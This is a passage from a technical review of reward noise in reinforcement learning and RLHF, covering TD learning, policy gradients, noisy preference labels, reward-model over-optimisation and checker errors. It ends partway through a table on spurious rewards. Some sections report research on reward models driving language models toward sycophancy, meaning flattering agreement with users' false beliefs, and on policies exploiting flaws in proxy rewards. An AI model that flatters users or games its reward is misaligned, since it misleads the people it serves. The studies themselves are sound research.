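The first term is the same penalty that arises from label noise. The second appears because a fluctuation in the weights moves the target as well as the prediction. If both move together, the gap between them barely changes, so the noise biases training towards weights that give successive state–action pairs similar gradients.

The gradient for the network's last layer is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute. The table shows R for three choices of features, with γ = 0.99.

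| Features of current pair | Features of next pair | R if only the current pair is in the data | R if both are, each following the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| (1, 0) | (3, 0) | −1.97 | 4.06 |

If the next pair never occurs in the data as a current pair, the sum doesn't include the squared length of its feature vector, and larger features can lower R without limit, which can make learning unstable. With the features in the last row, a single weight w and a reward of zero, the prediction is w and the target is 2.97w. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step increases w by about 20 per cent, although the correct value is zero. Kumar and colleagues proved that TD learning on fixed features doesn't converge if R, computed from those features, is zero or negative.

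### Harm from implicit regularisation, and a repair

The experiments in *DR3* use offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. On recordings from two Atari games, the dot product of successive features, which measures their similarity, kept rising when the target used actions that might be missing from the data. It levelled off when the target used the next recorded action, and also in ordinary regression on observed returns. This matches the difference between the last two columns of the table.

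Kumar and colleagues also started training from a network that already played well. Its performance dropped at once and the similarity rose, while the training loss stayed small. Their remedy, also called DR3, adds the dot product of successive features to the loss as an explicit penalty. They tested it with two existing offline methods, CQL and REM, on 17 Atari games. The scores below are normalised and averaged over all of training.

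| Recorded data used | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| First 10% | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

The penalty also improved results by about 60 per cent on the harder tasks of D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, and helped on two robot manipulation tasks. Performance on Atari still declined from its peak in long runs, but less than without the penalty.

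These results are good evidence that overly similar features are part of the problem, but weaker evidence that noise causes the similarity, since the penalty would help whatever the cause. Kumar and colleagues did not test this directly by varying the noise in the rewards and measuring the features.

### Policy gradients: the average stays the same

A policy π gives the probability of each action. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, samples an action a, observes the reward r and updates the weights by

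θ ← θ + η r ∇log π(a)

A positive reward makes the sampled action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Noise ε in the reward adds ηε∇log π(a). If ε has mean zero and does not depend on the action, this term averages to zero. Its covariance is

η²σ²F, where F is the average of ∇log π(a) ∇log π(a)ᵀ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the action probabilities.

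*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proved the corresponding result for episodes with several steps. Random reward noise leaves the average gradient unchanged, and the variance it adds is at most proportional to σ²/K when each update averages K episodes. Buying more reward annotations can therefore compensate for noisier ones. For a given budget, the bound on the added variance is lowest for the annotations with the lowest product of cost and noise variance. Annotations that cost 3 and have a variance of 1 (product 3) are therefore better than ones that cost 1 and have a variance of 4 (product 4). Cheaper annotations have another advantage that this product doesn't include, because the extra episodes also average out the randomness of the agent's own actions.

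Averaging doesn't remove systematic error. If the reward contains a bias b that depends on the state and action, the expected squared error of the gradient is

(variance of one episode's estimate)/K + ‖∇B‖²

where B is the average total bias under the current policy. More episodes shrink only the first term. A bias that is the same for every action does no harm in an episode of fixed length, because B is then constant and its gradient is zero.

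With label noise, the covariance of the gradient noise at an exact fit is proportional to the Hessian of the loss, and the drift towards flatness depends on that loss pulling the weights back towards the fit. In policy gradients, the Fisher matrix takes the Hessian's place in the covariance, but reward noise alone does not pull the weights back. A policy with two actions shows what happens without this pull.

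### A policy trained on pure noise

Let the policy choose the first action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is its only weight, a logit. The derivative of log π is 1 − p for the first action and −p for the second. Now let the reward consist entirely of noise with mean zero and variance σ². The logit has no tendency to rise or fall, and the variance of each step is

η²σ² [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = η²σ² p(1 − p)

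The steps are largest when the policy is undecided and become very small when it is nearly certain. For η = 0.1 and σ = 1:

| Probability p | Typical change in the logit per step | Steps for a typical total change of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 1,100 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.003 | 100,000 |

The policy changes quickly when the two actions are about equally likely and slowly when one is almost certain, so it spends most of a long run with one action almost certain. With small steps, the probability of the less likely action after T steps is typically about 3/(η²σ²T). For the values in the table, that is 3 per cent after 10,000 steps and 0.3 per cent after 100,000. Chance determines which action the policy favours. The preference isn't permanent, because the logit will eventually wander back, but the waiting times become extremely long.

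A real difference between the actions counteracts this. If the first action earns Δ more than the second, the logit rises by ηΔp(1 − p) per step on average. The factor p(1 − p) slows the learning signal and the noise equally, so their relative strength is the same everywhere. For a policy that starts undecided, the chance that the logit ever falls to −L is then about

exp(−2ΔL/(ησ²))

if the steps are small and one ignores the randomness that comes from sampling actions. Take Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.1. With σ = 1, the probability of the better action has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever falling to 1 per cent. With σ = 3, the chance is 36 per cent. The policy would tend to recover from there, but it would need about 10,000 steps to regain a single unit of its logit. A lower learning rate, or averaging over more episodes, reduces the risk.

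### Premature commitment without reward noise

Policy-gradient methods can converge on a poor action even when every reward is exact. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a choice between two actions that always give rewards of 1 and 0. Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline from the reward, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. With a baseline of −1, the rewards become 2 and 1, so whichever action the policy samples becomes more likely, even the worse one.

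Chung and colleagues used the natural policy gradient, which divides the update by the Fisher information so that learning doesn't slow as the policy nears certainty. They ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three learning rates. The policy settled on the worse action in 5, 14 and 22 per cent of trials as the learning rate increased. They also proved that the policy can keep choosing the worse action for ever. With the ordinary policy gradient, the policy eventually finds the better action, but it can remain stuck for a long time.

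The variance of the gradient does not explain this. In a problem with three actions, Chung and colleagues compared two baselines that give the same variance, one above and one below the minimum-variance baseline. Some runs with the lower baseline ended on the second-best action, while all 15 runs with the higher one found the best. In a larger test, where an agent had to cross several rooms to reach the best goal, lower baselines again made the policy settle too early.

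*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this behaviour by the committal rate, which is how fast the probability of all other actions shrinks if the policy keeps sampling the same action. For the two-action policy and a constant positive reward, that probability falls in proportion to 1/T under the ordinary gradient and exponentially under the natural gradient.

Zero-mean reward noise also leads the policy to commit, but for a different reason. A low baseline consistently reinforces whatever the policy samples, while noise reinforces and discourages those samples equally often. Under noise, the policy ends up near certainty because it moves very slowly once it gets there. Some remedies, such as a bonus for keeping the policy random, address both problems.

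### Reward noise as a way to explore

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They add Gaussian noise to every reward, reduce it steadily to zero during training, and argue that it makes an agent try a wider range of behaviour. The noise should help most when rewards are rare, because an agent that has only ever received zero has no reason to change its behaviour, and noise gives it temporary, arbitrary goals.

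Ma and colleagues' central lemma compares one SGD step on clean labels with one step on noisy labels. The noise leaves the average output unchanged but makes the outputs differ more between inputs. They infer from this that the policy varies more and that the agent visits a wider range of states.

That inference is incomplete, because values can vary more without any change in behaviour. For example, if both actions are worth 0 in one state and 5 in another, the values differ widely, but the agent is indifferent between the actions in both states.

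The experiments are more persuasive. Ma and colleagues added reward noise to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and to SAC, which combines a policy with value networks and rewards randomness in the policy. The table shows the final agents' average return on four of the 18 tests. In tests marked "sparse", the agent receives a reward only when it reaches the goal.

| Task | SAC | SAC with noise | PPO | PPO with noise |
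|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot pushes a block, sparse | 0.0 | 75.6 | 0.0 | 40.3 |
| Hand turns a block, sparse | 0.3 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 60.3 |
| Robot pushes a block, dense | 13.4 | 18.1 | 12.4 | 17.4 |
| Ant-like robot runs, dense | 441.8 | 637.9 | 187.2 | 713.1 |

In another test, a car must climb out of a valley, with a small penalty for using force. Plain SAC learned to stand still, while the version with noise found the goal. ExploRS, a more elaborate method that includes a bonus for exploring, usually learned faster than reward noise and scored slightly higher on both sparse tasks in the table. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that noise works poorly when rewards are extremely rare or the task is very long.

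The PPO version draws new noise for each new experience, while the SAC version stores one draw with each experience and shrinks it over time. Because only the scale of the stored noise changes, a value network could temporarily learn it.

The wider exploration is consistent with the two-action calculation. Ma and colleagues' lemma concerns differences between states after a single step, whereas the calculation concerns how random the choice is within one state after many steps. A policy that always goes left in one room and always right in the next differs as much as possible between states, yet neither choice is random. Noise can produce such a policy, and the agent may then reach places it would otherwise miss. Reducing the noise to zero also limits how long the policy can drift towards an arbitrary fixed choice.

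An earlier experiment is less informative about noise because its random penalties did not average to zero. Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020), in *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, gave a simulated robot extra penalties at random moments and suggested that the randomness guards against overfitting. But a penalty of 5 in half of the steps before the robot reaches its goal lowers the average reward over those steps from −1 to −3.5, which widens the gap in reward between failure and success. One of the best results came from subtracting 1 at every step, with no randomness.

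### Breaking ties between equal rewards

Reward noise has also helped in training language models, apparently for a more specific reason. *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

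ReDit adds a small amount of fresh noise to each reward. Suppose four correct answers to the same question receive noise of 0.02, −0.01, 0.03 and −0.04. Dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.027 turns these into 0.73, −0.37, 1.10 and −1.46, which are as large as a normal learning signal. For that question, the model trains on pure noise, as in the two-action example.

With noise, accuracy after training rose on all three of the main tests.

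| Test | GRPO | GRPO with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 48.0% | 52.6% |
| Geometry3K (geometry with diagrams) | 43.1% | 44.7% |

Training was also much faster, and 1,000 steps with noise gave better results than 9,000 without. Ten times as much noise made the model worse.

Wei and colleagues calculated that the noise adds variance to a simple policy gradient equal to σ² times the trace of the Fisher matrix. They attribute the benefit to smoother training and wider exploration. When they replaced the pass-or-fail reward with a continuous score from a reward model, the noise had no visible effect. This suggests that the noise helps by breaking ties in the original rewards, since a general preference for flat solutions should not depend on ties. However, ReDit also outperformed dynamic sampling, another remedy for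 vanishing gradients, so removing uninformative groups may not explain the whole gain.

### Memorising random rewards

Fixed reward noise can mislead an agent as fixed label noise misleads a classifier. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) adapted the random-label test to rewards. They divided the states into three regions and, with some probability, multiplied the reward in each region by a random number between −1 and 1. The multipliers were fixed for each training seed, which determines the starting situation, but differed between seeds.

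With one seed, agents learned the altered rewards. With 100 seeds, they mostly ignored the alterations and learned the real task, but performance collapsed when every region had a random multiplier. This pattern arises because the alterations average out over many seeds. If a region has a 50 per cent chance of alteration, its average multiplier is 0.5, so its average reward is half the true reward. If alteration is certain, the average multiplier is zero and no true signal remains.

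The result held for balancing a pole and for throwing a ball with a robot arm. The pole task is a weak test, because an agent that keeps the pole up to collect a random positive reward also solves the real task. In a third experiment, an agent uncovered parts of a handwritten digit and had to name it. With random labels, a large enough network memorised all 10,000 training images and failed on new ones.

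A random reward multiplier varies randomly only across seeds, so within one seed it is a systematic error tied to a region of states. An agent can seek out the regions where the reward is too high. Training in many different situations therefore protects an agent only if the errors differ between those situations.

### Flat reward surfaces

Two questions remain, whether reward noise leads to flat solutions and whether flat solutions are useful. In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) call a solution flat if small changes to the policy's weights do not lower the expected reward. They link flatness to robustness against disturbed actions, since a small change to the weights also changes the actions slightly. This link is looser than their title suggests, because a single change to the weights shifts actions in a coordinated way,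 while real disturbances can differ at every step.

Their experiments support the link. They used PPO to train simulated walking robots, with and without the flatness-seeking method SAM, and then added random noise to the robots' actions.

| Robot | PPO, undisturbed | PPO, disturbed | PPO with SAM, undisturbed | PPO with SAM, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,758 | 1,469 | 6,523 | 4,949 |
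| Hopper | 3,217 | 1,467 | 3,766 | 2,312 |
| Walker2d | 4,883 | 607 | 5,129 | 2,033 |

On HalfCheetah, SAM also reduced the largest curvature of the reward surface from about 15,000 to 276. The policies trained with SAM were more robust to changes in body weight and, in most cases, to changes in friction.

However, this flatness came from SAM, not from reward noise. When Lee and Yoon added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the rewards during training, PPO's score in the normal environment fell from 4,820 to 3,688 on HalfCheetah and from 4,780 to 2,204 on Walker2d. With SAM, the score fell less, from 6,530 to 5,990 on HalfCheetah and from 5,120 to 4,226 on Walker2d. Lee and Yoon did not report whether the noise made the reward surface flatter. Their result differs from the gains Ma and colleagues found with PPO, possibly because Ma and colleagues reduced the noise to zero before training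 ended.

Flatness can also be misleading in a policy. In the two-action example, the expected reward changes with the logit at a rate of Δp(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. The reward surface is therefore as flat when the policy is almost certain to choose the worse action as when it is almost certain to choose the better one.

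## 2022–2026: noisy human preferences and the reward models trained on them

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a reward model. When an annotator mistakenly picks the worse of two answers, the reward model receives a noisy label, and anything it learns from that label becomes a fixed error in the reward. This error inflates the scores of the same answers every time, so it doesn't average out over many training steps as reward noise that is independent at each step does.

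### How often annotators agree

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators compared summaries of online posts, and any two of them chose the same summary 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 73 per cent agreement among the annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. The researchers on the summary project did no better, agreeing on about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent of the easiest, although agreement rose to about 95 per cent when they discussed the comparisons.

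Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability ε. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement of 72 per cent means

(1 − ε)² + ε² = 0.72

which gives an error rate of about 17 per cent. A majority of three annotators would be wrong only 7.5 per cent of the time, and should agree with one further person in 78 per cent of cases. The summary project found 77 per cent when it compared such majorities with the researchers' choices. Random error therefore fits these figures well, but so would a taste that one person in six holds. The project usually collected only one label per comparison, which cannot reveal either.

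Agreement is lower for open-ended requests. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Leaving aside slight preferences, annotators disagreed on 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

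The newer HelpSteer3 has high agreement (κ = 0.89), partly because Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, calculated it after keeping only the three most similar verdicts on each pair and discarding pairs on which even these differed widely.

### Slips, tastes and shared biases

Asking the same person twice is the most direct test for slips. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined 683 pairs of nearly identical material in PRISM, a public preference dataset, with both items in each pair scored by the same annotator. In 20 per cent of the pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same friendly greeting 10, 50 and 100.

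The paper examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the text was identical. It classified 25 as answers with no real preference behind them and 14 as preferences the annotator formed on the spot. Whether a neutral reply about a celebrity seems balanced or evasive, for example, may depend on what the annotator has in mind that day.

Annotators with different tastes can disagree even when each is perfectly consistent. Zhang and colleagues found that answer style, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75 per cent of disagreements. Length played a part in 38 per cent of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in only 14 and 24 per cent respectively. A 60 to 40 split between people in favour of long answers affects a reward model in much the same way as a slight preference that everyone shares.

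Shared biases are the most dangerous of the three, because they push many labels in the same direction. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined four reward models and a sample of their training data. When only one of two answers contained technical jargon, annotators had chosen the one with jargon 54 per cent of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to differ mainly in how much jargon they contained. On these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges more than half of the time. The jargon test used only 100 pairs, but it suggests that a reward model can turn a slight skew in its data into a strong preference.

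Checking whether raters agree does not solve this problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same way, so they agree but are all wrong.

### Random flips in the Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap g between their rewards:

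p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), or equivalently g = log(p/(1 − p))

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can reveal only differences between rewards, since adding the same number to every reward does not change any prediction.

Now suppose that each recorded choice flips at random with probability ε. The record shows A as the winner if A won and the label stayed, or if A lost and the label flipped:

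p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the recorded preference is 0.74. The reward gap that fits it is 1.05 instead of 2.20.

| True preference for A | True gap | Recorded preference with 20% flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 |
| 1.00 | No limit | 0.80 | 1.39 |

Small reward gaps shrink to about 1 − 2ε times their true size, and large gaps shrink proportionally more. A single comparison cannot produce a gap above log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at ε = 0.2, however clear the true preference is. The order of the two answers stays the same as long as ε is below one half.

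The cap applies to each comparison separately. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, each with probability 0.9, so the true reward gap between A and C is 4.39. If annotators compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted gaps are 1.05 each, which puts A and C 2.09 apart. If they also compare A with C equally often, fitting that comparison alone gives a gap of 1.34. No three rewards can match all three gaps, and the best fit puts A and C 1.64 apart. Random flips therefore distort the gaps between answers but leave the ranking correct.

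### What a smaller gap does to the policy

RLHF normally maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes its answers than the reference did. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

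π(answer) is proportional to π_ref(answer) × exp(reward/β)

The policy depends on the reward and β only through their ratio. Noise that halves every reward gap therefore has the same effect as doubling β, and the policy stays closer to the reference. The table shows this for two answers that are equally likely at the start. The last column covers a different pair, in which the answers are equally good but one flatters the user, and annotators choose the flattering one 55 per cent of the time.

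| β | Better answer, clean labels (gap 2.20) | Better answer, 20% flips (gap 1.05) | Flattering answer (gap 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 89% | 60% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 88% |

Randomly flipped preference labels weaken the optimisation, and lowering β restores it. But lowering β makes a shared bias worse, because a small gap affects the policy in the same way whether it reflects quality or flattery.

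In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested this with questions in which the user expresses a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average in 30 to 40 per cent of cases. They then used best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger n made the chosen answers more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher, and more truthful on the rest.

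*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight bias in the data toward long answers.

### One stored label or several

The calculation with ε assumes that the reward model learns the probability that each choice is recorded. When a comparison has only one label, a flexible model can instead memorise the recorded choice, as image classifiers memorise wrong labels. The loss keeps falling as the reward gap in favour of that choice grows, so if the annotator made a mistake, repeated training can push the gap far in the wrong direction.

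Collecting several labels on the same comparison keeps the reward gap from growing without limit when annotators disagree. If four annotators choose A and one chooses B, the loss is lowest at a gap of log 4 = 1.39. No reward model can fit all five labels exactly, so they also keep SGD moving, as two copies of an example with contradictory labels would. Taking a majority vote removes both effects because it replaces the five labels with a single label for A.

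Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref using either majority votes or all the individual labels. For pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the model trained on majority votes gave its preferred answer an average winning probability of 0.66, compared with 0.58 for the model trained on all the labels. For pairs with strong agreement, the figures were 0.79 and 0.67. Training on all the labels therefore lowered the model's confidence on both kinds of pair, but the model still could not reliably tell divided pairs from clear ones.

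Memorisation is a practical concern because preference data can contain many wrong labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that between a small share and nearly half of the labels in public preference datasets are wrong, and reports that reward models memorise them. The errors are also more common for complex or ambiguous prompts, so they are not random as this report defines the term. Many projects limit memorisation by training on each comparison only once, as the summary project did with its reward models.

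### Over-optimising a fixed reward model

A reward model can be exploitable even if all its training labels are correct. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

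The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas describe the gain in gold score:

best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, so it acted only like early stopping.

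Ordinary random error in the scores cannot explain the decline in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same variance as the gold score, the gold score would keep rising, half as fast as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every training pair, the proxy may reward length far beyond the point where it is useful.

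They also found that four passes through the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one, whereas four times as many comparisons helped considerably. The data contained no wrong labels, so this test does not show how much harm repeated passes do when there are errors to memorise.

Methods that skip the reward model have the same problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons and uses the change in an answer's log-probability in place of a reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that performance under such methods also rises and then falls, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits this pattern well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

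Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons M and the permitted KL divergence K. Apart from constants, it grows as

√min(log M, K)

Because of the logarithm, adding data increases the gain only slowly. Where data are the limit, doubling the gain takes roughly M⁴ comparisons instead of M, or a trillion instead of a thousand. Increasing K much beyond log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

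They tested fixed label noise by drawing each label once from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which made 34 per cent of 300,000 labels differ from the gold model's ranking. The gain still grew at about the predicted rate, although the fit was looser. The noise was mild because training used each comparison only once and most of the errors fell on close pairs, where choosing the worse answer loses little reward.

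### Small common errors and rare large ones

The size of a reward model's rarest errors can matter more than how often it is wrong. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Reward model A adds an independent normal error of the same size to every answer's score. Reward model B scores answers exactly, except that it scores a random one in 1,000 answers 20 points too high.

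| | Pairs ranked correctly | True quality, best of 10 | True quality, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: small errors everywhere | 75% | 1.09 | 2.29 |
| B: rare large errors | 99.9% | 1.52 | 1.37 |

B works better for choosing among ten answers. Among 1,000 answers, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one has the 20-point error, and an answer with that error is then chosen regardless of its quality. The more accurate reward model therefore gives worse results under strong optimisation, and a test on ordinary pairs would not reveal this.

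The theory of independent errors, introduced in the first section, extends this to errors of unlimited size. With normal errors like A's, more selection always helps, and the best of 10,000 has a true quality of about 2.7. If the errors instead have a heavy tail, where the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², the largest of 10,000 errors is typically around 100. The winner then depends almost entirely on the errors, and its expected quality is only about 0.03. Selection achieves almost nothing in this case, but independent errors cannot make it worse than picking an answer at random. Selection can do worse than random only if the errors are tied to bad properties of the answers.

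Even light-tailed errors cause problems if they are larger for some answers than for others. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers with a quality between −1 and 1. Very high scores then nearly always belong to ordinary answers with large positive errors, because ordinary answers are far more common than exceptional ones. Selecting more strongly for high scores therefore cannot raise the expected quality much above 1. The result is worse than if the model made the same errors on the best answers too.

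### Experiments with flipped preferences

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of compared conversations, after flipping between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels. The average reward gap halved with 16 per cent of labels flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and with 33 per cent for one with 2 billion. The Bradley–Terry calculation predicts halving at 25 per cent for close pairs and at 19 per cent for pairs with a true preference of 0.9, so the gap shrank somewhat faster than predicted in the smaller model and more slowly in the larger one.

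Flipping 10 per cent of the labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy at ranking test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. This is what one would expect if noise shrinks the gap between two responses' scores but mostly preserves which response scores higher.

Wu then used the reward models to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the choices with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. The improvement shrank as more labels were flipped, and disappeared at 50 per cent. The corrupted models' own scores still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress. Because the judge was trained on the same dataset, the test could not detect biases already present in the original labels.

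The effect of label errors depended heavily on which pairs were mislabelled. Wu reversed 30 per cent of the labels, choosing either the closest pairs or the clearest ones. Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clearest left it largely intact. This is consistent with the findings of Aouad and colleagues, whose errors also fell mostly on close pairs, because their labels for those pairs were close to random and largely cancelled out. Wu reversed every close pair, so the wrong labels all pointed away from the truth.

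Benchmark results also suggest that reward models tolerate moderate random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 84 to 80 per cent when 25 per cent of the labels were corrupted at random, and to 53 per cent when all of them were. These figures measure only how well the model ranks test pairs, and Wu's results show that ranking accuracy can be a poor guide to the policy.

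### Can noise protect against over-optimisation?

Over-optimising a reward resembles overfitting, because in both cases a proxy keeps improving after performance on the real goal has stopped improving. Since noise can reduce overfitting, a noisy or imperfect reward might also reduce over-optimisation.

Random flips provide some protection because they shrink the reward gaps and keep the policy closer to its starting point. A higher β does the same with clean labels, and does it more evenly. Flipping 20 per cent of labels reduces a quality gap of 2.20 by 52 per cent but a flattery gap of 0.20 by only 40 per cent, so the bias towards flattery gains weight relative to quality.

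Wu's experiment shows another way noise can favour a bias. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 50 per cent, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39. At 50 per cent the labels contain no information, so the model had not learned this preference from them. The noise had removed the signal about quality but left length in place as a simple shortcut.

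Errors in the proxy reward models did not protect the policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which did better with larger and better-trained proxies. The drift towards flat solutions does not help these policies either, because it depends on fresh noise throughout training, and a finished reward model's errors are fixed.

Randomness is more promising if it changes which errors affect the policy's reward. Suppose a developer trains ten reward models with independent errors and picks one at random for each training step. Over many steps, the policy learns from their average, in which the variance of the error is a tenth as large, so exploiting a flaw in one model adds little reward. Averaging would not reduce a bias toward flattery that all ten models learned from the same annotators, or a mistake that every automatic checker makes.

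### Losses that allow for wrong labels

If a known share ε of the labels is wrong, the loss can take this into account. Let L(A, B) be the usual loss for a comparison that A won. A conservative loss, which Mitchell proposed in 2023 and *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) describes for DPO, mixes in the opposite verdict:

(1 − ε) L(A, B) + ε L(B, A)

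This is label smoothing applied to preferences. It stops the model from becoming too certain, but it doesn't undo the effect of the flips. A corrected loss subtracts the opposite verdict instead:

[(1 − ε) L(A, B) − ε L(B, A)]/(1 − 2ε)

This equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over random flips. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) takes the same general approach. It derives a way to recover clean rewards from a reward model trained on noisy labels, and a loss that trains an unbiased reward model directly.

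The two losses behave very differently when a flexible model can memorise a label. The table uses ε = 0.2 and a true preference of 0.9, which gives a correct gap of 2.20.

| Loss | Fitted gap with many independent labels | Gap with one stored label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.05 | Grows without limit |
| Conservative | 0.59 | Stops at 1.39 |
| Corrected | 2.20 | Grows without limit |

With many labels, the corrected loss recovers the true gap, while the conservative loss shrinks it a second time. With one stored label, the conservative loss is safer, because the corrected loss encourages memorisation more than usual. That loss falls towards minus infinity as the gap grows, even if the label is wrong. The corrected loss also depends on a good estimate of ε. If a developer assumes 25 per cent flips instead of the true 20, the fitted gap is 3.89. At an assumed 30 per cent, the corrected preference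 is 1.1, which is impossible for a probability.

Neither formula helps with shared biases, which need a remedy that targets the particular feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. This cut the share of cases in which reward models contradicted the human majority from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, without reducing overall accuracy on RewardBench. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps RLHF from making a model more sycophantic, but the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and they did not test it in training.

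Such corrections can also remove something people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that made reward models less dependent on length. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

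## 2025–2026: training on wrong verdicts from automatic checkers

A program that compares an answer with the known solution can make mistakes, though it seems more reliable than a reward model. It may reject "0.5" because the stored solution is "1/2", which is a false negative. Unit tests may pass a faulty program, which is a false positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker produced 10.4 per cent false negatives and no false positives. A language model in the same role produced 16.2 per cent false negatives and 33.6 per cent false positives.

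In 2025, two groups reported that language models could learn from verdicts far worse than these. Later work disputed the explanation and some of the data.

### Large gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, and changed only the reward rule. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500.

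| Answers that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
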